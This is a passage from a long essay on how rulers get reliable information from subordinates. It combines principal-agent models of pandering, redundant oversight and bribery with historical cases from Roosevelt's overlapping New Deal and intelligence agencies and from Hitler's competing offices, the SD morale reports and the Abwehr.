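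An adviser may pander even if he isn't afraid of the ruler and wants nearly the same things. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an agent who recommends one of several projects to a principal who may reject them all. The agent shares the principal's preferences, except that he ignores what she would gain by rejecting every project. He leans towards the project that will look better to her, even when another would be better for both of them. An engineer who badly wants a canal may propose the route the ruler will approve instead of the best one.

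Disagreement isn't proof of honesty either. According to Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a subordinate may defy an instruction in order to seem able, if only he knows how accurate his information is. A ruler who favors blunt advisers may therefore soon have several who contradict him only to impress.

Block (2001) argued in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* that yes men are mainly a problem in government, because a firm full of them loses money and tends to go bankrupt. Rulers get some feedback from lost battles and empty granaries, but it may come too late. Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe used competition among officials to explain Hitler's overlapping offices, but officials can compete to please a ruler without competing to inform him.

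### Leaving the work to someone else

Watchers may also fail to report a plot because they never looked for one. Suppose a search costs an agency 30 and finds the plot 80 per cent of the time, and each agency values the discovery at 40, whoever makes it. A single agency will search, because 80 per cent of 40 is 32. If another agency is already searching, a second search matters only when the first one fails, so it is worth 6.4 and the second agency will not search.

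Two agencies can find fewer plots than one. Suppose neither knows whether the other is searching, and both settle on searching equally often. Each is indifferent between searching and not searching only when the other searches about 8 per cent of the time. If both search at that rate, together they find about 12 per cent of plots, compared with 80 per cent for the single agency.

Ting found in his more general model that this kind of collective action problem can make several agents less effective than one. He also found that redundancy can help a principal whose agents have different preferences from hers, but that it helps less if even one agent's preferences are close to hers. A ruler with one agency he can trust therefore has less to gain from adding others. Redundancy can also be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away altogether, because an agency that fears abolition may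 work hard without a rival.

Timing also affects whether overseers investigate. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, modelled a chain of overseers, each of whom can only keep or dismiss the person directly below him. Their model leaves out collusion. If the overseers see whether a policy succeeded before they decide whether to investigate, none of them does. They keep their subordinates after a success and dismiss them after a failure, which the ruler could have done without them. Overseers who must judge before the result is known have more reason to investigate, and adding a second overseer can then make the agent work harder. So a ruler who wants an independent assessment of a general should ask for it before the battle.

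### Loyal but less able watchers

A frightened ruler may choose watchers who are bad at their work. Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's "Dictators and Their Viziers" with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their model, an able deputy is better at judging which plotters are likely to win. Suppose that 30 per cent of plotters are strong enough to win with the deputy's help, and that he gains 100 if he joins a plot that succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. An able deputy joins the strong plotters, but one who can't tell strong from weak would lose 40 on average by joining, so he stays loyal.

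If only 5 per cent of plotters were strong, the able deputy would have far fewer chances to betray the ruler, and his ability might be worth the risk. This is why Egorov and Sonin expect dictators to give up competence for loyalty especially when they are weak and vulnerable. Threats don't solve the problem, because a ruler must survive a betrayal to punish it. Zakharov (2016) argues in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* that dictators also have reason to prefer mediocrities because a subordinate with poor prospects elsewhere has more to lose if the dictator falls.

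In a newer model by Luo, Pantoja and Gehlbach, the deputy himself may seize power. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, describes three outcomes. A ruler who doubts he could win a contest for power may take no deputy at all, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. Most dictators choose someone neither too able nor too incompetent, such as Stalin's right-hand man, Vyacheslav Molotov. A very able ruler can risk having an able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk could in Turkey.

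If the ruler picks duller men, and each agency misses 40 per cent of plots, he needs four independent agencies to do better than two that each miss 20 per cent. The insecure ruler, who most needs good information, is therefore likely to have the worst informants, and he may appoint more of them to compensate.

### When rivalry informs

The inspector example shows how narrow the conditions can be. Let the governor lose *L* if anyone exposes him, and let each of *n* inspectors earn *R* for exposing him but suffer a cost *c* from the scandal. Let *t* be the chance that the ruler believes a false accusation and *F* the fine for a lie he detects. In a single round of dealings, the inspectors will refuse bribes and have no reason to lie if

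*L*/*n* + *c* < *R* < *F*(1 − *t*)/*t*

With two inspectors and no cost from the scandal, the reward must lie between 35 and 50 to prevent both bribery and lying. Adding inspectors lowers the minimum, as long as each can expose the governor alone. Evidence that the ruler can check raises the maximum, because it makes him less likely to believe a lie. But if he believes 60 per cent of false accusations instead of half, the maximum falls to about 33, which is below the minimum, so no reward prevents both. Even a reward within the range won't help if the inspectors don't look, or if the ruler pays them for agreeing with him.

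The ruler must also believe true accusations. Suppose he fines every accuser he disbelieves, including honest ones. With a reward of 40 and a fine of 50, the governor can again afford to bribe both inspectors once the ruler disbelieves more than about one in eighteen true accusations. A ruler who is unwilling to believe anything bad about an old friend will disbelieve far more than that.

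## Overlapping assignments that send disputes to the top: Roosevelt

As president of the United States from 1933 until his death in 1945, Franklin Roosevelt often gave two ambitious men overlapping jobs. Each then came to him with complaints about the other, so he rarely had to offer a reward to hear what was wrong with an official's work. His government is the usual example of overlap used well, and the way it worked is fairly easy to follow. Roosevelt was not an autocrat, however, since voters could remove him, Congress controlled his government's funding, and newspapers printed what his officials said about one another.

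### How a quarrel reaches the president

Roosevelt would set up an agency without fully defining the limits of its authority. Its head would eventually clash with another official who thought the same work was his. Neither could give the other orders, so both appealed to Roosevelt and, as Downs would have expected, each told him what the other was doing badly. Each then had to answer the other's criticisms. Roosevelt would have found little of this in their routine reports.

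One such dispute arose in late 1934 between Harold Ickes, who was Secretary of the Interior and also ran the Public Works Administration (PWA), and James Moffett, the Federal Housing Administrator. According to TIME's *HOUSING*, the White House summoned both men and put them on a three-way telephone call with Roosevelt, who was in Warm Springs, Georgia. They stomped out a few minutes later. Within the hour, Roosevelt's staff issued a statement over both their names that made Moffett responsible for people who could still borrow and Ickes for those who couldn't. Roosevelt had apparently left that boundary vague until the two men fought over it.

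In the classic account, *The Coming of the New Deal* (1958), the historian Arthur M. Schlesinger Jr. wrote that Roosevelt's favourite technique was "to keep grants of authority incomplete, jurisdictions uncertain, charters overlapping". Schlesinger admitted that this exasperated the people who worked under it, but he thought nothing else would so reliably keep the big decisions with the president. It also let Roosevelt see which man and which approach was better by making them compete. Schlesinger quotes Roosevelt as saying that a little rivalry keeps officials honest, since a man who handles a lot of public money will be more careful if somebody else in the field knows what he is doing.

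The political scientist Richard Neustadt put more weight on information. In *Presidential Power* (1960), he reports what one of Roosevelt's aides told him. The president would ask the aide to look into something complicated, and when the aide came back days later with what he had found, Roosevelt already knew it and something else besides. Roosevelt usually didn't say where he had learned it. After this happened once or twice, the aide became very careful about his facts.

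Roosevelt didn't need a second source on everything for this to work. Suppose an aide gains 10 if he shades a report undetected and loses 60 if the president catches him. He should expect to lose by shading once Roosevelt can check more than one report in seven, provided he can't guess which. If he would lose only 20, through embarrassment, Roosevelt must be able to check more than one in three.

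### Ickes against Hopkins

The best-known of these rivalries was over how to spend money on the unemployed. Ickes's PWA, which began in 1933, paid for large works such as dams, bridges and schools, and he reviewed the contracts slowly and carefully because he feared graft. Harry Hopkins, a former social worker, ran the relief agencies and wanted to get people off the relief rolls and into jobs within weeks. In April 1935 Congress appropriated $4.88 billion for work relief, and both men expected to direct the spending. TIME's *RELIEF* describes Ickes bustling into the White House soon after breakfast because he had read in his morning paper that Hopkins would divide the money.

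Roosevelt gave Ickes and Hopkins some power over each other. Ickes chaired the committee that recommended how to allot the money. But every application first went to Hopkins's new Works Progress Administration (WPA), according to a Roosevelt letter printed in a Swann Galleries auction catalogue. Hopkins's staff checked whether enough people on relief nearby had the right skills, and calculated what the project would cost for each year of work it gave one person.

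Ickes complained that Hopkins would waste the money. He wrote in his diary that Hopkins's domination of the programme would mean "thousands of inconsequential make-believe projects", and he told Roosevelt much the same. He also objected that cities had little reason to come to the PWA, which made them pay a large part of the cost, when Hopkins would build them something for much less. Hopkins, who called Ickes "stubborn and righteous" in his own diary, told the president that Ickes's projects were slow to start and spent too much on materials and too little on wages.

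Hopkins and Ickes met Roosevelt at his home in Hyde Park on 12 September 1935. Roosevelt had set that day as the deadline for applications in a letter that The American Presidency Project reproduces, and the allotment committee was to make its final decisions five days later. Roosevelt put jobs first, so he gave most of the money to Hopkins and left Ickes a smaller programme of large works. Hopkins's projects could employ more people per dollar. The U.S. Senate's *Activities of the Works Progress Administration* (1936) summarises his testimony to a House subcommittee that the whole works programme directly employed 3.8 million people in March 1936. For that many people over a year, $4.88 billion comes to about $1,280 each. A bridge that cost, say, $3,000 per man-year would have employed fewer than half as many for the same money.

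Roosevelt heard a good case against each agency from someone who knew the business, as the theory predicts. But the figures on man-years came from the staff of one of the two rivals. And the two men's interests did not conflict over how much to spend. Both ran spending agencies, so, like the two generals who want a bigger army, neither had any reason to tell Roosevelt that $4.88 billion was too much. He needed to hear that from someone in what The New Republic called the "Treasury crowd", on the administration's right wing.

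The decision didn't end the feud. In May 1936 Ickes tried to resign, partly because he believed Roosevelt had stopped him from pleading for the PWA before a congressional committee. Roosevelt denied this in a numbered list and refused the resignation. He didn't put both agencies under a new Federal Works Agency until 1939, and he chose neither man to run it. TIME reported that even then a House subcommittee, uneasy about how the WPA handled large projects, considered giving some of the WPA's money to the PWA.

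### Informants outside the departments

A dispute between officials reveals only what they know and choose to use, so Roosevelt also had people who reported to him privately. In the interview *Roosevelt's use of information*, the historian David Reynolds explains why the president relied so heavily on intermediaries, starting with the polio that had left him unable to walk unaided. The Lowy Institute's *The Personal President* adds that Roosevelt craved information, disliked faceless bureaucracies and distrusted his own foreign ministry.

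Roosevelt's wife, Eleanor, learned to inspect institutions for him when he was governor of New York. In her memoir *This I Remember* (1949) she recalls that her first reports disappointed him. She would tell him what was on the menu at a state hospital, and he would ask whether the inmates were getting that food. So she learned to look into the cooking pots and to check for beds folded away behind doors, a sign that they filled the corridors at night. As first lady she travelled constantly and brought back the same kind of detail from mines, farms and relief projects. She was a nearly ideal second source, since she collected the facts herself, could tell the president about them at dinner and had no ambition to take over anyone's department. But one person could visit only so many places, and people who knew she was coming could clean up beforehand.

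John Franklin Carter, a newspaper columnist and the author of several spy novels, was much less reliable. In February 1941 Roosevelt approved his proposal for a small secret intelligence unit that answered to the White House. Steve Usdin (2021), in *John Franklin Carter's Career as FDR's Private Intelligence Operative*, puts its cost at $64,000 in 1941 and $121,000 in 1943, and its eventual staff at 25. Carter advised Roosevelt to use "ignorance in the place of secrecy", by which he meant keeping separate teams unaware of one another, as Kautilya had wanted for the king's spies.

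Carter's sources were separate enough, but many were very unreliable. His deputy passed on reports that a "Siberian Army" under an American military genius, with 8,300 planes in underground hangars, would attack Japan within days. Another operative drove thousands of miles through Mexico and Texas, listing Japanese dentists and ice cream sellers as members of an imaginary spy network. Yet in December 1942 Carter also delivered a detailed dossier from the Polish underground on the murder of the Jews, with the first news of the Belzec camp to reach Washington. Usdin found no sign that Roosevelt ever lost confidence in Carter. Roosevelt routinely had Carter's reports shown to the army, the navy, the State Department and others who could judge whether they made sense, which gave him some protection but took up their time. The chief of the Army Air Forces, for example, had to read and answer a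 suggestion that bombing Japanese volcanoes would set off earthquakes.

Roosevelt did use Carter to cross-check a report at least once. In June 1941 he received a report that Martinique, a Caribbean island under France's Vichy government, was preparing to withstand a siege. At his request, Carter sent Curtis Munson, a Chicago businessman, to the island. Munson posed as a food consultant and concluded that the fears were overblown.

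That autumn Munson spent three weeks in California to judge the loyalty of Japanese immigrants and their children. He and Carter reported that, apart from a few people the authorities had already identified, they were no threat to national security, and that the government ought to protect them from their neighbours. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), who couldn't stand Carter, also thought mass removal unnecessary. The two opinions weren't independent, because Munson had interviewed FBI agents, but both were right. Roosevelt disregarded them, and in February 1942 he signed the order that led to the internment of about 120,000 people. More informants would hardly have helped, since he already had the correct answer.

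### Too many spymasters

By 1941 the FBI, the army and the navy each had an intelligence service with some claim to the job of catching spies in the United States. To these Roosevelt added Vincent Astor, a very rich friend and neighbour who had been gathering information for him with a circle of bankers, publishers and other friends who called themselves the Room. According to Peter Kross, Astor did most of the collecting himself, sailing his yacht as far as the Marshall Islands, then ruled by Japan. Roosevelt later made him Area Controller of Intelligence for New York. The FDR Library's *Socialite, and Spy Master* (2016) describes him preparing to meet men from all three services in an office above a railway terminal to discuss how to defend the city against sabotage and espionage.

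In July 1941 Roosevelt also appointed William Donovan, a lawyer and war hero, as Coordinator of Information. Donovan's office, which became the Office of Strategic Services in 1942, wanted to run secret intelligence worldwide. The FBI had been working in Latin America since 1940 on a spoken order from the president, and was already in a dispute with the army over a vague division of authority.

In January 1942 Donovan's aide showed Carter the master plan for a worldwide service, and Carter promptly wrote to Roosevelt that it was "very hazy on actual operations". The criticism may well have been fair, but Carter also asked for a chance to try his own scheme. A week later Roosevelt gave the FBI responsibility for all of the Americas, and noted on the directive that Donovan and Carter should keep out of Canada and South America. He evidently preferred a clear boundary to another quarrel in this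 case.

The overlap also made the services withhold information from one another. Adolf Berle, the State Department official who managed the payments to Carter, suggested that the FBI give Carter's people no confidential data and no access to its files. This kept Carter's reports from simply repeating the FBI's, but a competent person with access to the files might have thrown out the material on the ice cream sellers before it reached the president.

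### "The president needs help"

Every dispute that went up to Roosevelt took some of his day. Neustadt (1963) told a Senate subcommittee, in *Statement of Dr. Richard E. Neustadt*, that once officials start pushing a dispute upwards, they have no very satisfactory place to stop short of the White House. He was speaking of presidents in general, and he warned that a president who judges the issues others bring him may have little time left to search for information of his own.

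Roosevelt's own advisers had made a similar complaint in 1937. He had asked Louis Brownlow, an expert on public administration, to lead a study of the executive branch with two colleagues, and he approved their report before it went to Congress. The President's Committee on Administrative Management (1937) found more than a hundred separate agencies that were supposed to report to him, and compared them to the barns, shacks and silos of an old farm, built without any plan. It asked how anyone could know the affairs of so many agencies, and warned that the president might be deciding on incomplete information. Meeting each of a hundred agency heads for half an hour a week would take fifty hours. The committee wanted to put all the agencies into twelve departments, which would reduce that to six hours, and to make one person responsible for each administrative activity.

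This is nearly the opposite of what Schlesinger admired. The committee's other main proposal, though, was a handful of White House assistants with "a passion for anonymity", who would quickly bring the president what the departments knew. That would give him another way to get information without relying on the department heads, and without creating a new department for someone to defend. Congress rejected the plan and passed a weaker one in 1939, under which Roosevelt created the Executive Office of the President. Neustadt's *Approaches to Staffing the Presidency* (1963) concluded that experience had proved the committee's key ideas right, so he evidently saw no need to choose between them and Roosevelt's rivalries.

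In *Bitter Harvest*, Matthew Dickinson defends Roosevelt's competitive methods and recommends them to later presidents, but he gives them a narrower role. In his account, competition made the staff easier to manage, while nonpartisan staff agencies supplied the information Roosevelt needed. If he is right, Roosevelt learned less through rivalry among his subordinates than readers of Schlesinger and Neustadt might suppose. According to a Publishers Weekly review, James Lacey's history of wartime Washington, *The Washington War*, shows infighting that forced grudging compromises better than what one person working alone would have produced, but also officials who mostly put "the petty" ahead of "the crucial".

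It is hard to say how much of this Roosevelt planned, though some of it was clearly deliberate. Hugh Johnson, who ran the agency for industrial recovery, told The New Republic that his whole organisation was designed to maintain balance, with an industrialist and a labour leader sitting in on everything. That arrangement balances interests, but it doesn't necessarily produce better reports. But Roosevelt's government set up most of the new agencies in a hurry during the Depression, and he did try to coordinate them. *Franklin Roosevelt's advisory system* (Rowling, 1974) follows one attempt, the National Emergency Council, which brought cabinet members and agency heads together from late 1933. Roosevelt complained that it was like a New England town meeting, and that he ended up making speeches to it instead of listening. Rowling also blames Roosevelt, who never gave the council's director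 real authority because he wanted to make the final decisions himself.

Roosevelt's overlapping agencies probably owed more to habit than to design. He liked to deal with people one at a time and hated to delegate, which would have produced overlap whether or not he had a theory about it. He then made good use of the overlap. He also added to it in 1941, with Carter and Donovan, when he already had the Executive Office and the haste of 1933 was no longer an explanation. Hitler's overlapping offices look much the same on an organisation chart, which is a reason not to judge the method by the chart.

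### What losing cost

Ickes lost the main fight of 1935 and lost the PWA in 1939, but he was still Secretary of the Interior when Roosevelt died. Carter had accused Hoover in print of trying to create an American gestapo, and Hoover thought Carter was a crackpot, yet both kept their positions under Roosevelt.

An official who lost a dispute could also take his case to a congressional committee, as Ickes wanted to, or to a journalist. Five days after the meeting at Hyde Park, Pearson and Allen's newspaper column *Merry-Go-Round* (1935) treated the "death battle" between Ickes and Hopkins as something readers already knew about. Roosevelt could have read much of what he learned in the paper, so it is difficult to credit the overlapping assignments with all of it. Congress also limited Roosevelt's control. Dearborn (2018), in *Foundations of the Modern Presidency*, argues that the 1939 act rejected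 the idea of a president in complete control of the executive branch, so some of Roosevelt's officials always had to satisfy Congress as well.

If a ruler imprisons or kills the losers of disputes, officials have to be much surer of winning before they start one. Suppose an official gains 40 if the ruler takes his side and loses 10, perhaps through a smaller budget, if the ruler doesn't. He should complain about his rival whenever he thinks his chance of winning is better than one in five. If he would instead lose 400, because he may go to prison, he should complain only if he thinks his chance is better than ten in eleven. The officials most likely to be that confident are the ruler's favourites, who may not have the better evidence.

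## Competition without comparison: Hitler's overlapping offices

Hitler rarely punished senior officials for losing a dispute. He had Ernst Röhm, the leader of the Nazi Party's storm troopers, murdered in 1934, but *Bureau Competition and Economic Policies in Nazi Germany, 1933-39* (Volckart, 2003) found that most losers kept their titles and much of their income. With so little to lose, officials quarrelled constantly. Their quarrels ought to have kept Hitler about as well informed as Roosevelt, but he avoided comparing what they told him.

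Historians call Hitler's system polycracy, rule by several competing power centres under one leader. The old ministries carried on, and the party built its own offices beside them. In the early years the Foreign Ministry competed with two party offices, one under Alfred Rosenberg and one under Joachim von Ribbentrop. In each region the Gauleiter, the local party chief, competed with the state's administrators. Heinrich Himmler led the SS, which had begun as Hitler's bodyguard, and in 1936 he also took over the police. As police chief he was nominally under the interior minister, but as head of the SS he answered only to Hitler.

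Hitler also appointed special commissioners whose tasks overlapped with those of other officials. Hermann Göring already commanded the air force and governed Prussia when Hitler put him in charge of the Four Year Plan in 1936. His job was to prepare the economy for war, which the economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, thought he was largely doing already. Volckart studied four agencies that made economic policy before the war and lists ten more that he left out.

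The people under these agencies often couldn't tell who governed them. In August 1934 a grocers' association in the Saxon town of Chemnitz told its members that the ministers of agriculture and economic affairs were fighting over them, and that nobody knew who would win. At a meeting in Berlin, an official from the agricultural side reminded the grocers' representatives that Germany still had concentration camps.

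### Design or drift

Historians have long disagreed about how much of this Hitler intended. Karl Dietrich Bracher argued that Hitler kept his subordinates divided to protect his own position, since none of them could overrule the others and all of them needed him. Martin Broszat, Hans Mommsen and Peter Hüttenberger thought the disorder was largely unplanned. In Broszat's account, offices multiplied as Hitler gave urgent tasks to men he trusted, who then built organisations of their own. Mommsen called Hitler in some respects a weak dictator. Hüttenberger, whose 1976 essay did much to establish the word polycracy, described a shifting bargain among the party, the army, big business and, later, the SS.

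Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, finds no systematic policy of divide and rule. He quotes Hitler's remark in 1941 that he had "totally lost sight of the organisations of the Party", which suggests that Hitler didn't design the disorder in his government. But Hitler protected it by undermining his interior minister's attempts to unify the administration, and he watched for any subordinate whose growing power might threaten his own.

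How Hitler handled disputes mattered more to the quality of his information than his motives did. Roosevelt settled disputes after hearing both sides, while Hitler usually waited until one side had won. Kershaw attributes this partly to Hitler's belief in struggle and partly to his image as a leader who was never wrong, which backing a loser would have damaged. A ruler who waits for a winner learns who is stronger but little about whose reports are accurate. Officials understood this too. Volckart found that Hitler tended to confirm powers that an agency had already seized, so seizing powers was a better use of an official's time than collecting evidence for him.

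### What the offices competed to supply

Kershaw takes his title from a speech of February 1934 by Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the Food Ministry. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he meant to achieve, so everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". He added that those who guessed correctly would one day see the law changed to confirm what they had done. Hitler supplied broad aims, such as removing the Jews from Germany, and his subordinates competed to turn them into policy.

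According to Kershaw, Hitler gave two Gauleiters in conquered Poland, Albert Forster in West Prussia and Arthur Greiser in the neighbouring Warthegau, ten years to make their regions wholly German. He asked only that they report success at the end, and each wanted to report it first. Both had Poles and Jews expelled and murdered, but Forster also improved his results by registering hundreds of thousands of Poles as Germans with little examination. Greiser complained about this to Himmler. The rivalry had therefore exposed a doubtful claim, as the theory of opposed interests predicts. But Hitler had left the methods to the two men, so the complaint changed little.

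In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected that they couldn't keep the killings secret, and said that someone should consult Hitler. Greiser replied, "I myself do not believe that the Führer needs to be asked again." He explained that Hitler had already told him to use his own judgement about the Jews. By then Greiser had recommended killing 100,000 of them.

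Breton and Wintrobe (1986), in *The Bureaucracy of Murder Revisited*, offer an economic explanation for this kind of initiative. Nazi officials on trial, including Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, said that they had merely followed orders. Breton and Wintrobe argue instead that in large bureaucracies a superior lets it be known what he wants, and subordinates compete to provide it. The journal article *The bureaucracy of murder* (2004) summarises their model as a trade, over time, of subordinates' "informal services" for "informal payments". The payment might be a promotion, a larger staff or control over a new field. No court would enforce such a bargain, so each side has to trust the other to return the favour. An official does far more than his orders require because his rivals are doing the same. *A terrible efficiency* (2019), a book that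 applies the model to many more cases, describes these officials as entrepreneurs looking for the most efficient way to commit genocide.

Competition of this kind produces more of whatever the superior rewards. Hitler rewarded zeal, and his officials carried out mass murder that he didn't have to plan in detail. Hitler rarely wanted to hear that a policy was failing, and an official who told him so might have lost the work to a rival who promised to succeed.

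Volckart also tested the model on economic policy, which it explained less well. If agencies competed to satisfy Hitler, those that fell from favour should have changed their policies to suit him. Schacht should have answered the Four Year Plan with an even more radical scheme for making Germany self-sufficient, but he did not. Richard Walther Darré, the agriculture minister, retreated further into his own theories about blood and soil. Volckart argues that losers had little reason to adapt because they kept their incomes, while the ambitious did best by taking over other agencies' responsibilities. The two findings are compatible, because officials who persecuted people could do what Hitler wanted and enlarge their own offices at the same time, and the victims had no ministry to defend them.

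Officials could also use Hitler's known wishes to silence a rival. In 1936 the German Labour Front, the Nazi replacement for the trade unions, wanted to run an exchange for estate agents in Frankfurt, which the economics ministry regarded as its own responsibility. The Labour Front said it was protecting "Aryan" agents from Jewish competition. In Dresden, meanwhile, it was obstructing the local estate agents' organisation on the grounds that these agents turned German soil into a commodity. Anyone who compared the two cases could see that it wanted control. The ministry did not want to argue against antisemitism and settled for a seat on the exchange's board.

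### How reports reached Hitler

Somebody still had to put such cases together for Hitler, and the way he worked made it unlikely that anyone would. The cabinet, which he hated chairing, had stopped meeting by early 1938, so ministers had no regular occasion to contradict one another in front of him. He also disliked reading files. A former adjutant, Fritz Wiedemann, recalled getting decisions, even on important matters, without Hitler ever asking to see the papers. At his house in the Bavarian mountains, Hitler didn't leave his room before two in the afternoon, and he spent most evenings watching films.

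The ministries reached Hitler through Hans Lammers, the head of the Reich Chancellery. On 21 October 1938 Lammers wrote to Hitler's adjutant to beg for an appointment, because urgent business had been piling up since Lammers last reported in full on 4 September. In those seven weeks Germany had nearly gone to war over Czechoslovakia. During the war civilian business went increasingly through Martin Bormann, who ran the Party Chancellery, the party's central office. Kershaw cites research showing that Hitler intervened in civilian affairs more often than historians once thought. But he usually did so at the prompting of one of the few leaders who saw him regularly, and he heard only that leader's side of the matter.

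Limited access to a ruler reduces his chance of comparing rival accounts more than his chance of hearing any account at all. If each side in a dispute has a one-in-five chance of getting its account to him, independently of the other, he will hear from both sides in 4 per cent of disputes and from only one in 32 per cent, eight times as often. If the gatekeeper is himself a party to the dispute, as Bormann often was, the ruler may never hear the other side.

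When an unwelcome opinion did reach Hitler, he could use the overlap between offices to bypass the person who held it. In the economic crisis of 1935–36, Schacht, his economics minister, and some industrialists resisted the pace at which he wanted to rearm. Hitler responded with a memorandum on the Four Year Plan, the only major policy document he wrote himself between 1933 and 1945. He gave copies to Göring and the war minister but not to Schacht. He had heard Schacht's objections, and he dealt with them by giving much of the work to Göring, who didn't share them.

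Military affairs were different, because from the middle of the war Hitler held daily conferences and intervened constantly. In November 1942 the Red Army surrounded the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad, and Göring promised to supply it by air. By his own later account, Kurt Zeitzler, the army's chief of staff, told Hitler in Göring's presence that the air force couldn't do it. Hitler could compare the two reports directly, and he chose Göring's, which let him keep his plan to hold Stalingrad. The army had asked for at least 300 tons a day, and the air force delivered little more than 100.

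### The secret reports on public mood

The regime's best source on what Germans thought was the SS Security Service (Sicherheitsdienst, or SD). From 1939 its home department, under Otto Ohlendorf, compiled regular secret surveys called *Reports from the Reich*. Ohlendorf wanted honest reports, though he was no dissident. In 1941 and 1942 he commanded a unit that murdered about 90,000 people in the occupied Soviet Union, most of them Jews. *Nazi Domestic Propaganda and Popular Response, 1943-45* (Kirwin, 1979) describes the SD's network of around 10,000 informants, many of them not party members. They listened in shops, trams and hairdressers' salons and among their own families, and their instructions were to describe the public mood as it was.

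The survey topics for August 1943 included how people saw the war, whether Germany might settle with the Soviet Union, and the sale of early potatoes, according to an Archivportal-D listing, *SD-Berichte zu Inlandfragen* (1943). The reports could also be very frank. In December 1942, when newspapers and radio were under orders to say nothing about the Sixth Army, the SD reported that people in many parts of the country had heard that the Russians had encircled 80,000 to 100,000 men at Stalingrad, and that they feared a second Verdun. The rumour was right about the encirclement, but more than twice as many men were trapped.

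By late 1943 the SD was reporting that many Germans no longer trusted their leaders. Its *Basic Questions Regarding the Mood and Attitude of the German People* (1943) says that people had learned to read between the lines of the newspapers and were turning to neutral and enemy news. They complained that party leaders demanded sacrifices while enlarging their country houses, and that such men "preach water but drink wine". Yet faith in Hitler himself was "virtually unshaken" and had grown in recent months.

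Many Germans probably did excuse Hitler while blaming the men around him. But people could be executed for defeatist talk, so they had reason to praise him to strangers, and no SD officer could safely report criticism of him. Kirwin considers the SD's reports by far the most convincing German source on morale, but he found that the national surveys softened what the local offices had sent in and were cautious about attitudes to the party and the political leadership. The SD was therefore most reliable on subjects such as food and newspapers, where the truth didn't reflect directly on Hitler.

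The regime had many other reports to compare with the SD's. Party branches, 43 regional propaganda offices, senior judges and prosecutors, and district governors all described the public mood. Most had worse incentives than the SD. On the first day of the war Hitler had made every party official responsible for morale in his own area, so officials who reported on morale were also reporting on their own performance. The party's reports from the countryside around Aachen for December 1942 and January 1943 didn't mention Stalingrad. A reader who compared them with the SD's survey would have seen at once which to trust.

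Bormann's Party Chancellery was the one office that received both kinds of report. Bormann saw that the SD kept recording the party's loss of prestige, and he treated this as an attack on the party. The reports were therefore compared one level below Hitler, in the office of a man whom the better source embarrassed. Whether Hitler read the surveys regularly is uncertain. In a passage reprinted by the Mazal Library, Ohlendorf's lawyers at his postwar trial said that he could approach Hitler only through his SS superiors, Himmler and Reinhard Heydrich. The lawyers had a reason to stress his lack of influence, but SS officers generally did have to go through Himmler.

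Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, was the first to move against the surveys. On 18 February 1943 he gave a speech calling for "total war", and the SD reported that many listeners were critical. Furious, he argued that the reports spread defeatism and pressed for far fewer people to receive them. That summer the SD replaced them with a less comprehensive series. According to a defence document in Harvard Law School's Nuremberg collection, Goebbels got Himmler to stop the original series, and Bormann tried to take control of the SD before he turned against it. In the summer of 1944 Bormann forbade party members to work with the SD, and Robert Ley gave the same order to the Labour Front. These orders ended the national surveys, but local SD offices went on reporting, and Bormann was still complaining about one of their reports in April 1945.

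Goebbels meanwhile relied on sources he found more agreeable, such as his own regional offices and letters from the public. In March 1943, while the SD reported a low point in morale, he noted in his diary that the latest survey of letters was very positive. People who write to a propaganda minister are a poor sample of the population, and his regional officials depended on the local Gauleiter's goodwill. Kirwin concludes that one flattering letter counted for more with Goebbels than ten negative SD reports.

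The reports could still change decisions when nobody powerful was threatened. The Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IV* includes a defence claim that SD evidence persuaded the Party Chancellery to keep the universities open during the total war campaign. Ohlendorf's lawyers were trying to save his life and may have exaggerated, but the claim is plausible because Bormann lost nothing by learning that the universities were useful.

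American analysts, who did not have to please any Gauleiter, reached many of the same conclusions as the SD just by studying German broadcasts and newspapers. In a sample from March and April 1943, every inference they made about German morale that researchers could later check was correct. However, Goebbels shaped his propaganda partly in response to reports on the public mood, so the Americans were to some extent getting the SD's findings second-hand.

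### The Abwehr and the SD

The SD also watched a rival intelligence service, the armed forces' Abwehr, which Admiral Wilhelm Canaris ran from 1935. A 1936 agreement left military espionage to Canaris and political police work to Heydrich's side, but both services kept agents abroad and collected material against each other. Heydrich wanted to take over the Abwehr's work, which, according to the theory of opposed interests, made him well suited to find out whatever Canaris was hiding.

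Canaris was hiding a great deal. Hans Oster, one of his closest colleagues, helped organise a plot to overthrow Hitler in September 1938. The plotters gave up when Britain and France conceded part of Czechoslovakia at Munich. Oster later warned the Dutch military attaché that Germany was about to invade the Netherlands. He and Canaris also protected a group of men inside the Abwehr who wanted to end the regime.

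The first serious clue came from a third service. In May 1940 Göring's code-breaking and telephone-tapping office deciphered messages from the Belgian ambassador to the Vatican, which showed that a German visitor to Rome had given away the coming attack in the west. Hitler ordered both Canaris and Heydrich to find him. Oster's circle had sent the visitor, a Munich lawyer named Josef Müller, and Canaris now sent him back to Rome to investigate the leak. When one of Canaris's officers later concluded that Müller was guilty, Canaris suppressed the report. Redundancy had helped detect the leak, but the people who had caused it controlled one of the two investigations.

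The next exposure began with an inquiry into currency smuggling by an Abwehr man in Munich. It led investigators to an operation in which Hans von Dohnanyi, who worked with Oster, had saved a group of Jews from deportation in 1942 by registering them as Abwehr agents and getting them into Switzerland. In April 1943 the investigators arrested Dohnanyi, Müller and the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, and Oster lost his post. Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces' high command and Canaris's superior, then had the prosecutors drop the treason side of the case. Like the inspectors who had approved a dishonest governor's accounts, Keitel had his own reasons to keep the matter quiet, since a treason trial inside his command would have embarrassed him badly.

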